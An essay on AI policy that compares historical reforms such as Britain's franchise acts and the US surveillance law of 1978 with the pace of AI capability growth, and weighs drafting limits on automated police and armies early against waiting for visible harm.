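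Acemoglu and Robinson argue that the elite extended the vote because it feared revolt. This explains the reform acts of 1832 and 1867 better than the later ones. The 1884 act owed a good deal to competition between parties, since the Liberals hoped farm workers would vote for them.

In 1918 the government's need for people gave them a strong claim to the vote in a different way. Under the old rules, men had to live in one place for a year to qualify, so millions of soldiers and munitions workers had lost their votes by moving. Politicians could hardly hold an election without the men who were fighting the war. Women's war work also strengthened their case, but Parliament still decided who got the vote, and it excluded women under 30, including many who had made shells.

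If a government had fought that war with machines, it would have had no soldiers to embarrass it and few munitions workers to thank. The competition between parties that helped in 1884 might survive automation, because a party can gain from new voters whether or not they have jobs. But it would survive only if elections still decide who governs.

Britain also offers some support for putting certain reforms first. The Bill of Rights of 1689 forbade the king to keep an army in peacetime without Parliament's consent, 82 years before Arkwright's mill. Parliament widened the vote later, while industry was transforming the country. A country could likewise decide who may command automated soldiers before it has any. However, Parliament could enforce the rule of 1689 partly because kings needed its consent to raise taxes. A government with its own income from AI might not need a legislature in the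 same way.

### How Americans found out about the spying

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 followed a series of revelations about domestic spying. In March 1971 burglars broke into a small FBI office in Media, Pennsylvania, stole files and mailed them to newspapers. The files showed that the bureau was spying on student and civil rights groups. In December 1974 the reporter Seymour Hersh revealed in the New York Times that the CIA had spied on Americans at home, which its charter did not allow. A month later the Senate set up a committee under Senator Frank Church, with the power to demand documents and testimony.

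The Church Committee found that the CIA had opened nearly 250,000 letters. The National Security Agency (NSA) and its predecessors had obtained copies of millions of telegrams from three companies over 30 years. The FBI had sent Martin Luther King an anonymous letter that he understood as urging him to kill himself.

Congress then required officials to get a special court's approval before wiretapping someone in the United States for foreign intelligence. They had to show probable cause that the target was a foreign power or its agent. The law came seven years after the burglary and more than 30 years after the first telegrams.

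This reform depended less than Britain's on the government's need for workers. Voters were angry after Watergate, the scandal that had forced President Nixon to resign, and Congress wanted to take back power from the presidency. But neither would have helped much if the spying had stayed secret.

The law worked reasonably well until an emergency. After the attacks of September 2001, President George W. Bush secretly authorised the NSA to intercept some Americans' international calls and emails without the court's approval. The New York Times exposed the programme in December 2005. In 2008 Congress passed section 702, which made much of this kind of collection legal.

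Changes in technology had weakened the law too. It treated cables and radio signals differently. As international calls moved from satellites to fibre-optic cables, the government later complained, it needed court orders for messages it had once been free to collect. A rule about who must approve an action probably stays useful longer than a rule tied to a particular technology.

### Leverage and exposure after AGI

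Both cases suggest that reform usually needs a period when the harm is visible and the people who suffer it, or their allies, can still act against it. AGI could shorten or eliminate this period, depending on how fully machines replace people.

Exposure could become harder for the same reason. Any of the people who opened those 250,000 letters could have told a reporter, but AI agents doing the same work would presumably disclose it only if somebody had designed them to. However, a digital system can record everything it does. Those records might give investigators better evidence than the senators had in 1975, but only if the people under investigation could not alter them or keep them secret.

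What the public learns about an AI company can depend on the company's permission. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by the evaluation group METR, estimated from internal company data that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before October 2025. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. That is a respectable reason, and METR kept the right to disclose that evidence had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it. Even so, the public has to take much of the result on trust, whereas a committee like Church's could have demanded the evidence.

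California's SB 53, a 2025 law, protects certain employees of large AI developers who report catastrophic dangers. Introducing such protections early is sensible, because they will be of little use once few employees know what the AI is doing.

### Two years of lawmaking

AI is also changing much faster than cotton mills or telephones did. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the length of task AI can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person, is doubling about every 3.6 months.

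If a law took two years to pass, the length of the tasks that models can manage would therefore double about 6.7 times (24 ÷ 3.6) in that period, a roughly 100-fold increase. If legislators began when the best public model could manage 27-hour tasks, they would finish when models could manage tasks of about 2,700 hours, or 16 months of one person's full-time work.

The result depends heavily on the doubling time. Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025), who introduced the measure, found that the length of tasks AI could manage had doubled about every seven months since 2019. At that rate, AI would manage tasks only 11 times as long after two years. *METR Time Horizons*, an online analysis from early 2026, found growth of about tenfold a year but predicted that it would slow in 2026 or 2027. November's figure is still about tenfold a year, so the slowdown had not appeared by then.

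This does not mean that AI will affect society 100 times as much after two years. One of the original researchers, writing for METR (2026) in January, warned that doubling the length of task a model can complete does not double the work people can hand over to it. A model that needs help half as often may fail in more complicated ways, so each failure takes longer to fix. Some jobs also require success at least 98% of the time, while the measure is based on tasks that models complete half the time. The tasks are mostly self-contained software and research problems, but most projects that last for months require people to work together. On tasks that require viewing and using a computer screen, the lengths models could handle were 40 to 100 times shorter. Even for software, the estimates are very uncertain. METR's estimate for one model was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a range from under two hours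 to more than 20.

AI is also weaker at tasks whose answers can't be checked automatically. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes a test in which models designed new AI evaluations and METR's staff judged none of them useful.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared estimates based on benchmarks with data on how AI performs in real work inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. If the gap stayed at 33-fold, it would represent only 18 months of progress, because 33 is about five doublings. But Naam also finds that the gap is growing, with OpenAI's real-world figure rising much more slowly from June to October than benchmark-based forecasts implied. If that continues, AI would change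 much less during the two years a law takes than the 100-fold figure suggests.

The length of tasks AI can complete can also understate how soon it threatens civil liberties. Reading a private message takes a few seconds, and AI could do it long before it could manage a 27-hour software project. Legislators are already late in regulating some kinds of surveillance, however quickly task length doubles. By contrast, a law that requires several people to approve an automated army's orders does not become obsolete when the robots improve.

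### How AI laws have fared

The European Union's AI Act is the most ambitious attempt so far to regulate AI as a whole. The European Commission proposed it in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and legislators had to add a chapter on general-purpose models during the debate. They published the final version in July 2024. The Act is due to take full effect in August 2028, seven years after the proposal, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026).

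| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| February 2025 | Bans on certain uses of AI |
| August 2025 | Rules for general-purpose models |
| August 2026 | Most other rules |
| December 2026 | Further bans that legislators added in 2026 |
| December 2027 | Rules for high-risk uses, such as in policing and the courts |
| August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI inside products that other EU laws already regulate |

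The order in which the EU's rules take effect is encouraging for civil liberties in one respect, because the first bans covered some of the most alarming uses of AI, including social scoring and, with exceptions, live facial recognition by police in public places. But the EU has postponed the broader rules for policing and the courts from August 2026 to December 2027.

One reason was that standards bodies had not finished the technical standards that tell companies how to comply. They missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and according to the European Parliament only one standard was ready by October 2026. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes more cosmetic than real and says the EU has only gained time. She thinks the act demands too much of high-risk systems, so applying it sooner would hardly satisfy her.

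The revision that delayed these rules also expanded restrictions on nonconsensual sexual deepfakes and AI-generated images of child abuse, as Philip Haynes notes in ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation*. These harms are easy to understand and have identifiable victims. In the United States, Congress likewise passed the Take It Down Act in 2025 against intimate images published without consent, including deepfakes, while broader AI bills stalled.

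Congress has spent much of its effort on whether states may regulate AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to drop a proposed ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, drafted a federal framework that would override state AI laws for three years. A safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

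By September the mood in Washington had changed. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that would give AI companies a legal duty of care and let the government block unsafe models, but would also override state laws. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that, as alarm about AI grew, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders to hold a vote on their own bipartisan bill. But at the end of the month, *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (News From The States, 2026) described a weak measure on electricity costs as the only one Congress could plausibly pass before the November elections.

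Those elections gave the Democrats both chambers, and AI became an issue in the contest to lead them in the Senate. Hickenlooper (2026), a Democratic senator from Colorado, wrote to both candidates on 19 November that the Senate was acting "too slowly". He proposed a special committee on AI and suggested that Congress consider banning AI that improves itself. One candidate, Chris Van Hollen, replied with a plan for enforceable rules now and a longer-term framework, including mandatory independent evaluation of leading companies (Giella, 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan in Chuck Schumer Senate Majority Leader battle*).

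By late November, the United States had several drafts but still no general federal law on advanced AI. The new majority will not be able to pass one alone. Hickenlooper expected the Democrats to hold at most 56 Senate seats, and most bills there need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster. The president can also veto a bill, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

These proposals also focus much more on companies than on the government. In his letter, Hickenlooper asks for outside evaluations, protection against cyber and biological attacks, and rules to hold developers accountable. Nothing in it would limit how police or soldiers use AI. Even if Congress passed all his proposals next year, people who want political reform to come first would still be waiting for the reforms that matter most to them.

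### Preparing early or waiting for harm

Leicht argues in *The Most Dangerous Time in AI Policy* that AGI could damage governments' ability to make good decisions just before they have to decide what to do about superintelligence. He expects at least a few years between AGI and superintelligence. In that time, AI could replace large numbers of office workers, including young people and members of wealthy, politically powerful groups. Their anger might lead to a crackdown on the technology or to welfare promises that the government cannot keep. Countries without access to the best AI could fall behind, and some might start a war before a rival became too strong. Legislators who struggled to understand social media would face many urgent warnings at once and might not know which to take seriously.

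Leicht therefore wants governments to prepare now by planning for job losses, spreading access to AI across countries and recruiting officials who understand it. But he would not write detailed rules for superintelligence yet. He thinks such rules won't be politically possible, and people won't know enough to write them well, until AGI is in wide use. This is a reasonable response to Collingridge's dilemma, because a competent government is useful whatever the technology turns out to do.

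It only partly addresses the concerns of reform-first writers, however. Leicht worries mainly that governments will be too confused to choose well, while reform-first writers worry that governments will be too powerful to need anyone's consent. Recruiting AI experts to the interior ministry might make a government less confused but also less dependent on consent. His argument also assumes that superintelligence does not follow AGI almost immediately. If it did, there would be no time to write the rules he wants to postpone.

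Others would wait longer because legislators rarely act until they can see the harm. History mostly supports them. Parliament acted only after riots and Congress only after scandals, and the EU tightened its rules on deepfakes while delaying rules on less vivid harms. Waiting would also give reformers better AI for drafting laws and explaining them to voters, a use Hall proposes.

AI could help most with research and drafting. Suppose a law takes 24 months to pass, with six spent on research and drafting and 18 on bargaining and votes. If AI made the research and drafting ten times faster, the law would take 18.6 months. If the length of tasks AI can handle kept doubling at its current rate, it would be about 36 times greater when the law passed than at the start, instead of 100 times greater. That is a substantial improvement, but legislators would still have to agree with one another, and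 the most powerful opponents of a reform could use AI too.

Waiting for harm is dangerous if the harm removes people's ability to respond. Legislators can pass a better law after facial recognition leads to a wrongful arrest, but probably not after a successful coup. A crisis can also produce the wrong reform. The Patriot Act, which widened the government's surveillance powers, became law 45 days after the attacks of September 2001. Even at today's rate, the length of the tasks AI can complete would grow by only about a third in that time. So legislators can keep pace with AI when they are frightened enough, but civil liberties may suffer.

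The Justice Department moved that fast partly because it had already asked for many of those powers before the attacks. Reformers could prepare in the same way, by drafting limits on automated police and armies now and finding sponsors in both parties. They would then have bills ready to pass when a smaller scandal drew public attention.
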